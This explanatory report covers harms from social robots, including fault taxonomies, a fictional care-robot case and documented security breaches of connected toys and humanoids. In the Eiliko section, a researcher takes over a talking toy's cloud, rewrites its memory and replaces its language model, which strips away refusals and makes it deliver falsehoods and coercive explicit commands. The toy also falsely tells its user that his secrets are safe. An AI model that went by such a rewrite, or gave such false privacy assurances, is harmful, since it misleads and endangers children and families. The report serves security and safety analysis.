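# Anticipating unforeseen harms from social robots: software faults, security breaches and unintended circumstances

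## What social robots are and why some of their harms go unforeseen

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with ordinary people in everyday places such as homes, schools, hospitals and shops. Examples include companion robots that chat with older people, robot toys, and care robots that fetch drinks or give reminders about medicine. A chatbot on a screen is not a social robot because it has no body. A welding arm in a car factory isn't one either, because it works inside a safety cage and the people around it are trained to handle it.

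Social robots can harm the people around them in ways their makers did not expect. The harm may start with a software fault, or bug, which is a mistake in the robot's code or configuration. It may also start with a vulnerability, a weakness that lets someone read the robot's data or control it without permission. A security breach occurs when someone uses that weakness. Finally, harm may come from an unintended circumstance, a situation the designers did not consider, even if the code is correct and nobody is attacking the robot.

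In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) use "social robot" more broadly, to mean any robot that works among the public, including self-driving cars. They note that this is wider than usual. Most of their reasoning about accidents also applies to social robots in the narrower sense.

### The parts of a social robot and the trouble each lets in

Winfield and colleagues use Pepper, a humanoid robot, as their example of an advanced model. It has 25 sensors, including four microphones, two colour cameras and two accelerometers, which measure changes in its motion. It also has 20 motors, a touch screen on its chest, loudspeakers and a WiFi connection. A computer inside the body reads the sensors, works out what to do and sends commands to the motors.

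Much of a modern social robot sits outside its body, though. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues describe an imaginary teddy bear called RoboTed in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*. The bear produces its voice on board but relies on a cloud service (the maker's or a supplier's remote computers) to recognise a child's words and compose a reply. In some products, a language model, which is an AI system trained on text, generates what the robot says and sometimes what it does. RoboTed also has a child-minding mode that makes a parent elsewhere its remote operator, able to watch, listen and speak through the toy. Other robots also take commands from a phone app.

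Sensors fail mostly because of circumstances such as dim light, dirt or a blanket over the camera. The onboard computer is the obvious place for software faults, and a wrong command to the motors can make the robot shove or trip someone. An outsider is more likely to get in through the app, the home network or the cloud account, and can then use the cameras and microphones. All the robots of one maker or model that depend on the same software and cloud servers form a fleet, and one bad update or stolen administrator's password could affect every robot in it. A language model can produce a harmful sentence without a bug or an intruder if a child says something that nobody tried in testing. A remote operator can make mistakes, and may not be the person the family thinks is watching.

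Leaving parts out of a robot closes some of these routes to harm. Purrble, a commercially sold plush toy that calms down when a child strokes it, cannot move apart from vibrating and has no network connection through which a remote intruder could reach it. Its decision-making is little more than a counter that adds a point for a touch on the back and subtracts 20 when the toy is turned upside down. But nobody can change the software after manufacture, so any bug stays. Winfield and colleagues also list dependency among the toy's risks, since a child who relies on it for comfort may be more anxious when the batteries run out.

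### The robot that raised no alarm

To show how a serious failure might happen, Winfield and colleagues invented an accident and worked through it as investigators would. Rose, an elderly woman, lives in a retirement complex with an assisted-living robot. The robot fetches drinks, reminds her about her medication, operates her television and is meant to call for help if she falls or stops moving. One day Rose climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard, slips, and lies on the kitchen floor until a neighbour happens to visit. The robot has alerted nobody, and a paramedic notices it moving between the living area and the kitchen with no evident purpose. Rose recovers fully.

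The robot did not cause the fall. The investigators' question is why it stayed silent, and they find four routes by which it could have raised the alarm:

- Rose could have called out. She was too weak for the microphones to pick up her voice from more than two metres away, and the robot was further off than that, most likely because it had lost the data that would have given her position.
- The robot's own sensors could have registered the fall. They were damaged, almost certainly because a cleaner wiped the whole robot with disinfectant every week, on the instructions of the retirement complex.
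- Sensors around the flat could have registered it. Their data reached the robot through a central home hub, and the wireless link to the hub had been dropping in and out over the previous 24 hours.
- Rose could have used her fall bracelet. She had forgotten to put it on, and it too sent its signal through the hub.

Even if the robot had detected the fall, it could not have alerted anyone, because its outgoing calls also went through the hub.

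Winfield and colleagues analyse the case using the Swiss cheese model, which comes from James Reason's work on organisational accidents. The model treats safety as a stack of defences, such as backup systems, alarms, staff training, management decisions and regulation. Each defence has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese. A hole in one slice does little damage if the next slice covers it, but an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

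Rose's flat also shows why counting the slices can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four alarm routes fails one time in ten, independently of the others. All four will then fail together one time in ten thousand. But if they all depend on a hub that is down one tenth of the time, they will all fail together at least one time in ten, however many routes the designers add. Winfield and colleagues therefore make a backup connection over the public mobile network their top recommendation.

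The link may have dropped because an update introduced a bug into the hub's software, or because an intruder got into the hub and interrupted the connection, deliberately or not. The cause could also be a circumstance that no designer had considered, such as Rose tidying the hub away into a metal cupboard. In each case the neighbour finds a woman on the floor and a robot that has not sent an alert. *Helping or watching it happen* (2026), a study of how people respond to robot failures in a game, points out that users often have only the robot's visible behaviour to infer a cause from. According to Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, earlier research found that the relation between symptom and cause is often unclear even to trained roboticists. Some safeguards work without a diagnosis. A mobile connection that bypasses the hub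 would help in all three cases.

### Errors of execution and errors of conception

One problem in the story came from the software's design, not from damaged equipment. The robot's log showed that its software had registered the lost connection and played several spoken requests for help. This function worked as written, but its programmers had directed the requests to Rose, who most likely did not understand the problem. The investigators recommend that such alerts go to a maintenance engineer.

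Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018), in *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*, would call this a design fault, which arises when designers leave certain scenarios out. They distinguish it from an implementation fault, which is an error in building the system, such as a bug. Developers can prevent some implementation faults through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property, but only to the extent that they have stated the right properties. Sileno and colleagues consider design faults inescapable because the real environment is always richer than any model of it. An incomplete model may still work if the environment is stable enough to produce only a few minor exceptions. They argue that the assumption of stability often fails when the environment consists of people, because people behave in such varied ways.

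Psychologists make a similar distinction for human error. Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023), in *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, take it from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel: a slip is a correct plan carried out wrongly, while a mistake is a wrong plan. This matters for anticipating harm because testing a robot against its specification can expose slips but will not expose a mistake in the specification itself.

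Honig and Oron-Gilad offer the fullest classification. They define a fault as anything that puts the system into an error state, an error as a system state that can lead to a failure, and a failure as a departure from normal or correct service. For example, poor lighting (fault) may disrupt a robot's face recognition (error), so that it greets a woman by her husband's name (failure). Their definition of "fault" is much broader than "software fault", since it includes poor lighting. They also count behaviour that the designers intended as a failure if it strikes people as wrong, because users take such behaviour for a malfunction.

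Honig and Oron-Gilad then divide failures into technical failures and interaction failures. Technical failures come from the hardware or the software. Software failures may stem from the design, from communication between modules (data that are missing, garbled, mistimed or duplicated) or from processing, as when a program crashes or its logic rests on a bad assumption. Interaction failures arise from uncertainty in the robot's interactions with people, other machines and its surroundings. They include violations of social norms, such as a robot looking away from the person it is talking to, and human errors, which may be slips, mistakes, lapses of memory or attention, or deliberate violations such as steering the robot into a wall. Honig and Oron-Gilad also rate a failure's severity by its effect on the robot's functioning and on people's willingness to keep using the robot. For example,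 a robot that insults a patient may still function perfectly but make people on the ward unwilling to keep using it.

Most of Rose's case fits this scheme. The data missing from the hub are a communication failure, and the forgotten bracelet is a lapse. A security breach fits less well, because it combines a deliberate act by an outsider with a weakness in the software and so falls on both sides of the main division. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a workshop report from 2023, raises a broader objection. Analysts of conversation treat a successful exchange as a joint achievement, so when talk between a person and a robot breaks down, all participants share the blame, and the split between technical and human error may be less absolute. The spoken alert that Rose did not understand is an example, since it could equally be classed as a problem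 of software design or of interaction. The scheme is probably more useful as a checklist of places to look for problems than as a way to classify accidents afterwards.

As a checklist, it also shows gaps in the research. Of the 52 studies of failure that Honig and Oron-Gilad reviewed, almost all dealt with technical failures. Only a few examined violations of social norms, and none focused on human errors. Research up to 2018 therefore had least to offer on social norms and human errors, where designers are most likely to misjudge users.

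### Hazard, risk and the kinds of harm

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A robot crawling across a dark hallway is a hazard, and the risk is higher in a frail person's home than in a laboratory.

For a long time, "harm" in this setting meant mainly physical injury. BS 8611, a British standard published in 2016 as a guide to the ethical design of robots, broadened the definition. According to Winfield and colleagues' study of robot toys, the standard defines an ethical harm as anything likely to undermine people's psychological well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability that the harm will occur, given the frequency and severity of people's exposure to the hazard. These definitions are the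 basis of ethical risk assessment, a method for finding ethical hazards at the design stage.

RoboTed illustrates the wider notion of harm. Its battery can overheat and an adult can trip over the toy, which are ordinary safety hazards. A child may also come to believe that the bear has feelings for her, which is deception even if nobody intended it. She may tell it a secret without realising that her parents are listening. Her parents may rely on the child-minding mode and leave her alone for too long. Winfield and colleagues consider this risk serious enough to suggest removing the mode. A thief may obtain recordings of the child and her home. The 2020 accident paper adds injury to a person's dignity, which is a particular concern in care.

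Some of these harms can occur without a robot, since any online service can leak recordings. Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, separates informational and institutional harms, such as bias, opacity and loss of privacy, from the bodily and relational harms that a robot's physical presence adds: collision, unwanted touch, blocking someone's way, dependency, and deception through social cues. A robot can create these added problems even when its AI is simple. Its physical presence also changes what counts as a safeguard, because a person can contest an unfair recommendation a week later but has to stop a robot before it hurts someone. Küçükuncular asks that human override be possible in practice, not only on paper.

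Makers are also responsible for foreseeable misuse, which is use they did not intend but could reasonably have predicted. Much human behaviour is predictable in this sense. Winfield and colleagues repeat a list from an older analysis of industrial robot accidents: people misread labels or never see them, use their hands to test things, think about something else while working, and grow complacent after long exposure to a danger that has not yet hurt them. These habits give some reason to doubt the last and lowest-ranked of their own recommendations for Rose's flat, which is to advise the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot. The complex has the robot disinfected to control infection, and that need will remain after the advice is forgotten. Anyone who sells a robot to a care setting could predict that staff will wipe it down, so a casing that tolerates disinfectant would be a more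 reliable solution.

### Why Winfield and colleagues expect more accidents than with factory robots

They predict that social robots will have more accidents per robot than industrial ones. Social robots work close to people, with no cage. Their users include children and frail or disabled adults, who get little preparation, whereas operators of industrial robots take training courses and follow strict safety rules. Factories arrange the workspace to suit the machine, while a home is cluttered, constantly changing and full of people whose movements are hard to predict. These differences also widen the range of possible harms. Social robots take on roles, such as helping an old person to live alone or supporting the development of an autistic child, that make people depend on them in ways nobody depends on an industrial robot.

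Industrial experience gives the argument some support. A Finnish study cited by Winfield and colleagues analysed 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006. Only about a fifth happened during undisturbed automatic running. Many happened while workers were dealing with a disturbance, and the cause was usually a sequence of events that had been difficult to foresee. If robots are most dangerous when routine breaks down, they could be dangerous in a kitchen with a toddler, where interruptions are common.

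Still, this is a forecast rather than a measurement. The United States has at least partial counts for industrial robots, and one federal agency found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Winfield and colleagues knew of no comparable record for social robots and call for one. Part of their case also depends on a broader definition of an accident, which includes harms that factories have no category for, such as a child's misplaced trust. Even if social robots cause more incidents in this broad sense, they may not injure more people, and many, including Purrble, are too small and weak to do much bodily damage.

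### Unforeseen by whom?

After an accident, a company may say that nobody could have foreseen the harm, when often it is only true that nobody on the team did. A harm can also be unintended but anticipated, as when a team foresees it and goes ahead anyway, much as a doctor prescribes a drug knowing its side effects.

In a 1936 article, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton identified five reasons why people fail to anticipate the results of their actions. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* describes two of them, ignorance and error, as the most pervasive. The third is Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest", which Dana, Andrews and colleagues (2023), in *Socially Cognizant Robotics for a Technology Enhanced Society*, describe as wilful ignorance, in which people want the intended result so much that they do not look at the others. The remaining two are basic values, which people can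 undermine by pursuing them, and public predictions that prove false because they change people's behaviour. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, treats all five as limits on thinking and lists complexity alongside ignorance.

Each of them could arise with a robot like Rose's. The engineers may not know that care staff disinfect equipment every week (ignorance). They may assume that WiFi works as well in a flat as it did in the laboratory (error). With a launch date approaching, they may put off asking what happens when the hub goes down. They may be so committed to independent living that they don't ask whether relatives will visit less once the robot is there. And if the maker announces that the robot detects falls reliably, residents may stop wearing their bracelets, which makes the announcement less true.

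Someone already knew about almost all of these problems or could have predicted them. The cleaner knew about the disinfectant, and a network engineer could have said that home WiFi drops out. When a team did not know something that a cleaner, a nurse or a security researcher could have told it, the resulting harm was unforeseen but foreseeable. Dana and colleagues conjecture that all robot systems will still have unintended consequences, and that it may take deployment to discover them fully. This is plausible for much the same reason that Sileno and colleagues give for the persistence of design faults. But the conjecture is about robots in general, so it does not excuse a team for missing a particular harm that it could have foreseen.

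Harms caused by a combination of problems are the hardest to foresee. Each thing that went wrong in Rose's flat was ordinary by itself, and the sequence looks obvious only in hindsight. A team that listed 20 such problems would have 190 pairs and 4,845 sets of four to consider, and no team will think through them all. In this case it would not have needed to, because a sketch of how each alarm signal leaves the flat would have shown that they all pass through the hub and would all be lost if it failed for any reason.

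## Case reports of robots that failed or were breached in use

Rose's fall was fictional, but journalists and security researchers have documented real failures of the same kinds. The most detailed recent case concerns Eiliko, a palm-sized talking robot from the Chinese company Energize Lab. The technology outlet The Verge investigated it with Sammy Azdoufal, a French security researcher, and published the findings in October 2026.

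Azdoufal had come across a similar problem earlier in the year. According to Fortune (2026), he wanted to steer his DJI Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner, with a game controller, and he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. He extracted a security token, a piece of data meant to prove that he owned his device. The servers accepted it as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, which gave him access to live camera feeds, microphones and floor plans from strangers' homes. Any robot with a cloud service can have this fault, including social robots.

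### How a stranger rewrote a robot's memory

Eiliko is the smaller successor to Eilik, a desktop robot released in 2023. Notebookcheck's *Eiliko* describes a gadget that clips onto a bag or sits on a desk and reacts to touch and voice. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* explains that the robot sends its owner's speech to servers in Beijing, where software transcribes it and Alibaba's language model Qwen writes a reply. The servers then turn the reply into synthetic speech and send it back, so anyone who can change the servers' settings can change what the robot says.

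Azdoufal bought his robot in the summer of 2026, installed its app and reverse-engineered it. Every server address in the code used HTTP, which sends data unencrypted. Some of the servers also had no login check. He could read conversations, which the company stored as plain text, and change the settings that governed the robots' replies.

Energize Lab's system also analysed the conversations every night to build household profiles, with 24 categories of information such as names, ages, addresses and family relationships. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes the profile of a 52-year-old customer service worker, which recorded that she was kind, had difficulty trusting her family and felt isolated. Such details would be useful to a scammer. Azdoufal could search the conversations by keyword, and his search for "suicide" returned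 passages in which users asked about death. The company also kept photographs of children and short audio recordings at web addresses that anyone could open. Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*, from the French news outlet, reports that the company had promised in its privacy policy to delete the audio after processing.

The Verge tested some of this itself. Its reporter Sean Hollister bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. When he asked whether it shared what it heard, it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Within minutes Azdoufal had a complete transcript. This is better evidence than a description of the database, because Hollister could compare the transcript with a conversation he had just had. The robot's reassurance probably came from the language model, which has no obvious way to check how the servers are set up.

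Azdoufal then altered the memory of Hollister's robot and how its language model responded. The robot called Hollister "Martha", told him that his parents had died in a car accident and insisted that the Earth was flat. When he cited a teacher who disagreed, it replied that the teacher was wrong. It also advised him to keep away from people with green hair, a prejudice Azdoufal had invented for the test. In other tests, in English and French, Azdoufal switched robots to a different language model and a different voice. He says owners would have no indication of the change.

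Some safeguards worked at first. When Hollister asked about getting into a stranger's car, the robot warned him not to. When he asked whether vaccines cause autism, it replied that it was still learning about the topic, which avoids a false claim but would not help a worried parent. A few days later, Azdoufal asked him to reconnect the robot to the internet, and the robot then delivered sexually explicit, coercive commands. Such safeguards offer limited protection against an intruder, because an attacker who can replace the robot's language model can remove any refusals that come from its training.

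Azdoufal also said that an attacker could make such changes across the whole fleet at once. He demonstrated them on a few robots, so this is an inference, but a fairly strong one because all the robots depend on the same company's servers.

### Thirteen million conversations or eight

The Verge reported the figure of 13 million conversations, from about 68,000 active robots. According to Cybernews, Azdoufal gave a figure of about 8.3 million in his own report on the code-sharing site GitHub.

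The gap between 8.3 million and 13 million conversations doesn't seem to come from the larger figure covering more products. The 8.3 million already include both Eilik and Eiliko, while TechSpot attributes the 13 million to Eiliko robots. The figure of 68,000 robots also appears to cover both models. According to internal company data in Azdoufal's report, Energize Lab has made around 171,000 robots, most of them Eilikos. Owners have registered roughly 74,500 of these, and between 61,500 and 68,000 connected to the cloud within the past year. The two conversation totals may come from different dates or databases, or from different ways of separating one conversation from the next. "More than 8 million" is the safer figure for now. The exposure is about equally serious with either total, which works out at about 120 or 190 conversations per active robot.

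Azdoufal counted 103,956 distinct household internet addresses for Eiliko alone, which is more than the number of registered robots of all models. This is probably not a count of households, because internet providers often change a home's address. Reports also differ on the number of children's profiles. Clubic places more than 31,000 in the United States alone, whereas Cybernews gives almost 32,000 for the whole database. The figure seems more likely to cover the whole database, because the robots are also popular in Japan and it would be odd for nearly all the children to live in one country.

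### The maker's response, and what it could have known

The Verge spent over a month trying to reach Energize Lab through ten email addresses and LinkedIn, but at first received only a vague promise to pass the matter to the technical team and an automatic message from customer support. Azdoufal's 72-hour deadline also passed without result, and 42 of the 44 problems he could check remotely remained open. On 15 October, nine of the flaws appeared as CVEs, entries in a public register of vulnerabilities. Four are rated critical. The flaw that lets anyone change a robot's language model without logging in scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and Clubic gives 9.9 for the worst of the nine.

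The company has since apologised and acknowledged basic security problems, according to *Tehlikeli oyuncak! Dünyada tepki topladı, Türkiye'de satışta*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi. The company says it has closed outside access, disabled the interface that allowed remote changes to the robots' replies, and suspended their long-term memory. If so, nobody should be able to repeat the attack on Hollister's robot in the same way. But these are the company's own claims, and the changes don't obviously address every flaw. One of the nine CVEs, for example, concerns software updates that download without any verification. Someone independent would have to repeat the 44 checks to find out what Energize Lab has fixed.

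The software faults here were missing login checks, unencrypted connections and weak administrator passwords, many of which appear on the lists of common passwords that attackers try first. Azdoufal's access was a security breach, although he meant only to expose the flaws. Other intruders with less benign aims had already compromised a server that Energize Lab shared with two Pakistani organisations. In March 2026 they installed malicious software on it through the website of one of these organisations, a college in Rawalpindi. Azdoufal believed that only one permission check kept them from replacing the robots' firmware, the basic software that runs on the device, but he found no evidence that they had replaced it.

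The shared server comes closest to an unintended circumstance, because a team that builds a toy may review its own code carefully and never ask who else uses the machine that distributes its updates. The other problems were easy to foresee. The unencrypted addresses were in the company's own app, and a tester can find out in minutes whether a server accepts requests from someone who hasn't logged in. A login check would have blocked any message from an outsider, even one that few engineers would have predicted, in which the robot told someone that his parents were dead.

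### Bondu and Miko

Bondu is an American brand of plush toy that uses language models to talk with children. The security researcher Joseph Thacker looked into it because a neighbour had ordered two and asked him if they were safe. Thacker recalls in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* that his first impression was good. The toy was expensive, and the company's website had a page about safety and mentioned two certifications.

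He asked a friend, Joel, to help. About half an hour into his search, Joel noticed an unfamiliar address in a list of approved web domains that the company's site sends to browsers. It led to a page with a Google login button. Joel expected a portal for parents, but logging in with an ordinary Google account gave him access to the company's own administration panel.

From there the two researchers could read more than 50,000 chat transcripts, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. The only conversations missing were those that parents or staff had deleted by hand, according to Mynavi News' *AIぬいぐるみと子供の会話、約5万件が流出の可能性* (2026). The researchers could also see children's names and birth dates, relatives' names, and the objectives that parents had set for their child. They could see each toy's approximate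 location and whether it was awake, and they could restart it or update its firmware. They also found a second flaw that let them retrieve any child's profile by guessing its ID number.

The company responded much faster than Energize Lab. The researchers first emailed its support team at 4:43 pm on 10 January 2026. (Thacker's timeline has 2025, but this must be a slip, since the toy was using GPT-5, which OpenAI had not released by January 2025.) An hour later Joel contacted the chief executive on LinkedIn. He sent the full report at 6:44, and by 6:54 the panel was offline. The company fixed both flaws by the next day, looked for similar ones and found a few. It also started work on a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, and, according to Mynavi News, had a security firm step up its monitoring.

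Energize Lab and Bondu both failed to control access, but in different ways. Some of Energize Lab's servers didn't check who was sending requests. Bondu's panel required a login but accepted any Google account, without checking whether the person worked for the company. DJI's servers had much the same fault, accepting one owner's token for thousands of vacuums. A team that tests only whether its login page works would miss this kind of fault, but could find it by trying to log in as someone who should not have access.

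Bondu's design also limited the damage. The company automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period, and Thacker reports that an intruder could not listen through the microphone or change what the toy said during a live session. An intruder could apparently read a child's conversations but not take part in them. If the panel's firmware controls would have accepted software from outside the company, an intruder could perhaps have removed those limits, but Thacker's account doesn't establish whether this was possible.

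Much less is known about Miko, which makes talking robots for children. OECD's *AI Toy Maker Exposes Children's Conversations in Data Breach* reports that US senators revealed an unsecured database of thousands of the toys' audio responses to children. An AI system wrote this summary for the OECD's incident database, so the details call for some caution. The Miko database was open to the public, whereas Bondu at least required a Google account. The recordings contained personal details, possibly because a toy's reply can repeat a child's name or something the child just said. The summary mentions a federal investigation, but it doesn't include how anyone found the database or whether Miko has secured it.

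A few months earlier, a senior vice president of Miko had reassured parents in NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that the robot processes all visual data on the device and never sends them to the cloud, and that a physical shutter covers the camera. These statements may be true, but they don't address audio, and a parent who heard them could easily conclude that nothing private left the robot. Before release, a maker needs to check where each kind of data goes and tell parents about all of them.

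Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, tested Bondu, Miko 3 and a third toy and found that they collect extensive data on children. They would do so even if they were perfectly secure. At Bondu, the whole team shared customer support work, so everyone in the company had access to the transcripts. Thacker regards this access as a serious risk in itself, because attackers often trick or bribe support staff. Fixing the login would not remove this risk, since it doesn't depend on a bug.

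The Bondu case also raises the question of when an exposure becomes a harm. The company's access logs recorded no unauthorised visitors except the two researchers. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* nevertheless classes the case as an incident, meaning that harm occurred, and not as a hazard, because the flaw violated the children's privacy and a later repair does not undo this. That view has some merit, since two strangers did read private material, even if they meant well. Still, it puts access by two careful researchers in the same category as a robot injuring someone, and anyone who counts incidents should separate the two.

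### A collision in a shopping mall

In 2016 a security robot made by the American company Knightscope struck a toddler in a shopping mall. The cause can't be determined from the collision alone. The robot's sensors may have missed a child so close to the ground, which would be a hardware limitation. The software may have detected the child but chosen the wrong movement, which would be a software fault. Or both may have worked as designed while the child moved in a way the designers had not allowed for. Someone who had hacked the robot could also cause such a collision, although nothing about the event itself suggests this happened.

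Each of these explanations would require a different repair, but the hazard was foreseeable whichever one is correct. Toddlers visit shopping malls, and they are short, change direction suddenly and may run towards an interesting machine. A maker could test for this with a child-sized dummy that moves erratically, without knowing in advance whether the sensors or the software would fail.

Causes are even harder to establish for humanoid robots in public when the main evidence is a bystander's video. If a clip shows a humanoid lurching towards a crowd, the robot may have been regaining its balance after catching a foot, or its operator may have pressed the wrong button. An intruder may also have taken control, since IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a way of doing this to commercial robots. Only the robot's logs, its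 software version and the operator's commands could show which explanation is correct. Until investigators have them, calling the incident a malfunction or an attack is a guess.

### When the company disappears

Embodied, which made a companion robot for children called Moxie, closed in 2024. When robots depend on a company's servers, as Moxie did, the company's closure can disable all of them at once, even if the code has no bugs and nobody has attacked it. A child can lose a companion she talks to every day, and her parents have to explain why.

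This circumstance was foreseeable, though the designers may not have considered it. Young companies often fail, and Embodied's managers must have known that somebody had to keep paying for the servers. Such a maker can build a reduced mode that works offline, or arrange for another organisation to take over the service. It can also tell parents at the time of sale what will happen if it runs out of money. Purrble, the plush toy, would keep working if its maker closed because it has no network connection.

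The Gadgeteer reports that a video on Moxie's website announces the robot's return. The return may restore the service, but it does not undo a child's experience of losing the robot in the meantime.

The same dependence makes some security repairs painful. When Energize Lab suspended long-term memory, it presumably did so for every owner, including those whose robots had not been breached. A child may be upset when her robot forgets her name overnight, whether the cause is an attacker, a bankruptcy or a sensible precaution. A maker can plan for this too, for instance by deciding in advance which functions it would switch off in an emergency and how it would explain the change to families.

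### Why case reports cannot give a rate

A single well-documented case can prove that a route to harm exists. Hollister's test, for example, showed that a stranger could make a toy speak the stranger's words through the cloud. But a case can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many robots researchers examined without finding a problem, or how many they never examined.

Suppose 1,000 models of connected robot are on sale. Researchers examine 20 of them and publish reports on the five that have serious flaws. If the 20 were typical, about 250 of the 1,000 models have serious flaws. If the researchers chose those 20 because they looked carelessly made, the true number could be far lower, but the public would see the same five reports.

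How these cases came to light weakly suggests that such flaws are not rare. Thacker examined Bondu because his neighbour happened to have bought it, and he initially thought well of it, yet his friend got into the administration panel within about half an hour. After five or six years of looking for bugs professionally, Thacker says he expects to find vulnerabilities in nearly everything. His experience gives this judgement some weight, but people who hunt for flaws also tend to remember the products where they found them more than those where they didn't.

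Other biases lower the count. A breach is harder for a parent to notice than a robot knocking over a child, because the parent has no way of knowing that a stranger has read a transcript. HotHardware argues that a motivated criminal might have found Bondu's panel before the two researchers did, since they stumbled on it so quickly. Bondu's logs are some evidence against that, at least for the panel and the period they cover. Logs from a server with no login check will be less informative, because they can't link a visit to an account.

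Incident rates also depend on what one counts. The missing checks at Energize Lab can be counted as one insecure company or as up to 68,000 insecure robots. When a fault affects a whole fleet, the incident rate per robot can stay close to zero for years and then jump in an afternoon, so a low number of past incidents is poor evidence that a fleet is safe. Motor wear is different because its failures are spread across many machines and the early ones give some warning.

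Customer reviews can cover more people's experiences than journalists can through interviews. Honig and colleagues (2022) used reviews of domestic robots to study and classify the failures that owners describe. These reviews include dull, repeated problems in ordinary homes that would not make the news. Honig and Oron-Gilad had earlier found little research on users' own errors, and the review study partly addresses that shortage.

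Reviews don't provide a rate either. People often write them because they are delighted or annoyed, and a family may return a broken robot without writing one. The number of reviews also doesn't show how many robots are in use. Even a perfect sample of owners could only report problems they can see, such as a robot that gets stuck, stops charging or misunderstands them. An Eiliko owner could give the robot five stars without knowing that every conversation had been exposed.

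## Security tests of robots on sale

Most of the cases above came to light because somebody grew curious about one product. Security tests look for the same weaknesses more deliberately. Researchers who have permission to examine a robot, often simply because they own it, try to break into it and report what they find to its maker.

### How a test proceeds

Testers start by listing the ways an attacker could get into the robot. Besides the app, home network and cloud account, these may include Bluetooth, a software update channel and connectors inside the casing. The manual won't describe most of these, so testers record what the robot transmits and decompile its app to read the code.

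They then look for missing checks on each route. A robot may accept Bluetooth commands from any nearby phone without checking who sent them. A server may require a login but never check that the person owns the robot she is trying to control. The robot may install an update without checking that it came from the maker.

Even when a security check is missing, another defence may still block an attack. Testers therefore try the attack on their own robots. According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a researcher who calls himself tokay0 bought two Shark robot vacuums for this purpose. He took a digital certificate, the file that identifies a vacuum to the servers, from one of them and used it to control the other. This showed that one customer's vacuum could command another's, and he didn't have to take over a stranger's machine to prove it.

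Testing a robot that somebody else is using carries an extra risk, because the robot may move unexpectedly while a person is standing next to it. Partly for this reason, Open Robotics, which maintains the widely used robot software ROS, has a policy that forbids tests on robots in use without the owner's consent. It promises not to take legal action against people who report flaws in good faith and follow the policy.

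After confirming a flaw, testers tell the maker and wait before publishing. Alias Robotics, the Spanish security company behind *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, gives makers 90 days before publishing a new vulnerability. Publication warns owners and puts pressure on a slow company, but it can also help attackers. Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026) describes a flaw in an internet phone that attackers began exploiting soon after a public demonstration. A deadline is a compromise between these effects, and it works badly if the maker cannot update robots already in people's homes.

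### From household robots to ransomware on Pepper

Denning and colleagues examined the security of household robots in 2009. In 2017, Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of the security firm IOActive carried out a much broader survey, assessing more than a dozen robots and finding nearly 50 vulnerabilities. The robots included humanoids from UBTECH and from SoftBank, the maker of Pepper, as well as industrial arms designed to work beside people.

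IOActive's announcement of the study listed insecure communications, failures to check who was sending a command, weak encryption, memory errors and privacy problems. Cerrudo and Apa warned that an intruder could use such a robot to spy on people, to act in unwanted ways around them or, in extreme cases, to injure them. They demonstrated the physical risk on industrial arms. Companion robots are usually weaker, so for them the 2017 work is better evidence of spying and loss of control than of serious injury.

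Cerrudo and Apa described many of the flaws in March 2017 but withheld the techniques until August to give the robots' makers time to repair the flaws. By then SoftBank had told them that it planned to issue patches but had not released any, according to Fortune (2017). A spokesman for another company said that its products "undergo rigorous safety certification." In IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), Apa recalls that four of the six companies they contacted replied. Two promised repairs but never made them, and one vulnerability was patched more than a year later.

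The spokesman's answer confuses safety with security. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) adopts a distinction in which safety is about the damage a robot may do to its surroundings, and security is about keeping the surroundings from disturbing the robot. A certifier may confirm that a robot stops when it touches someone, but that result assumes the robot is still running its maker's software. An intruder who can replace the software may be able to remove the stop.

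In a 2018 demonstration, IOActive's researchers infected two SoftBank social robots, the humanoid Pepper and the smaller NAO, with ransomware, which is malicious software that disables a device until the owner pays. IOActive describes this as the first ransomware attack on robots. The software disrupted the robots' work and disabled the factory reset that an owner would naturally try. An attacker could profit just by disabling such a robot, because a care home that relies on one for daily activities might pay to get it working again.

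### The Unitree humanoids

Unitree is a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs. Its G1 humanoid has cameras, microphones, a speaker and speech-recognition software. The G1 is a general-purpose machine, but it has much in common with a companion robot because it listens, speaks and walks about near people.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) reported a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of Unitree's G1 humanoid, the step in which an owner gives the robot her WiFi details. Anyone within Bluetooth range could use the flaw to gain root access (full administrative control) to the robot's computer. The setup was encrypted, but Unitree had used the same key in every G1 and in other humanoids and robot dogs in its range, so anyone who extracted the key from one robot could use it on all of them.

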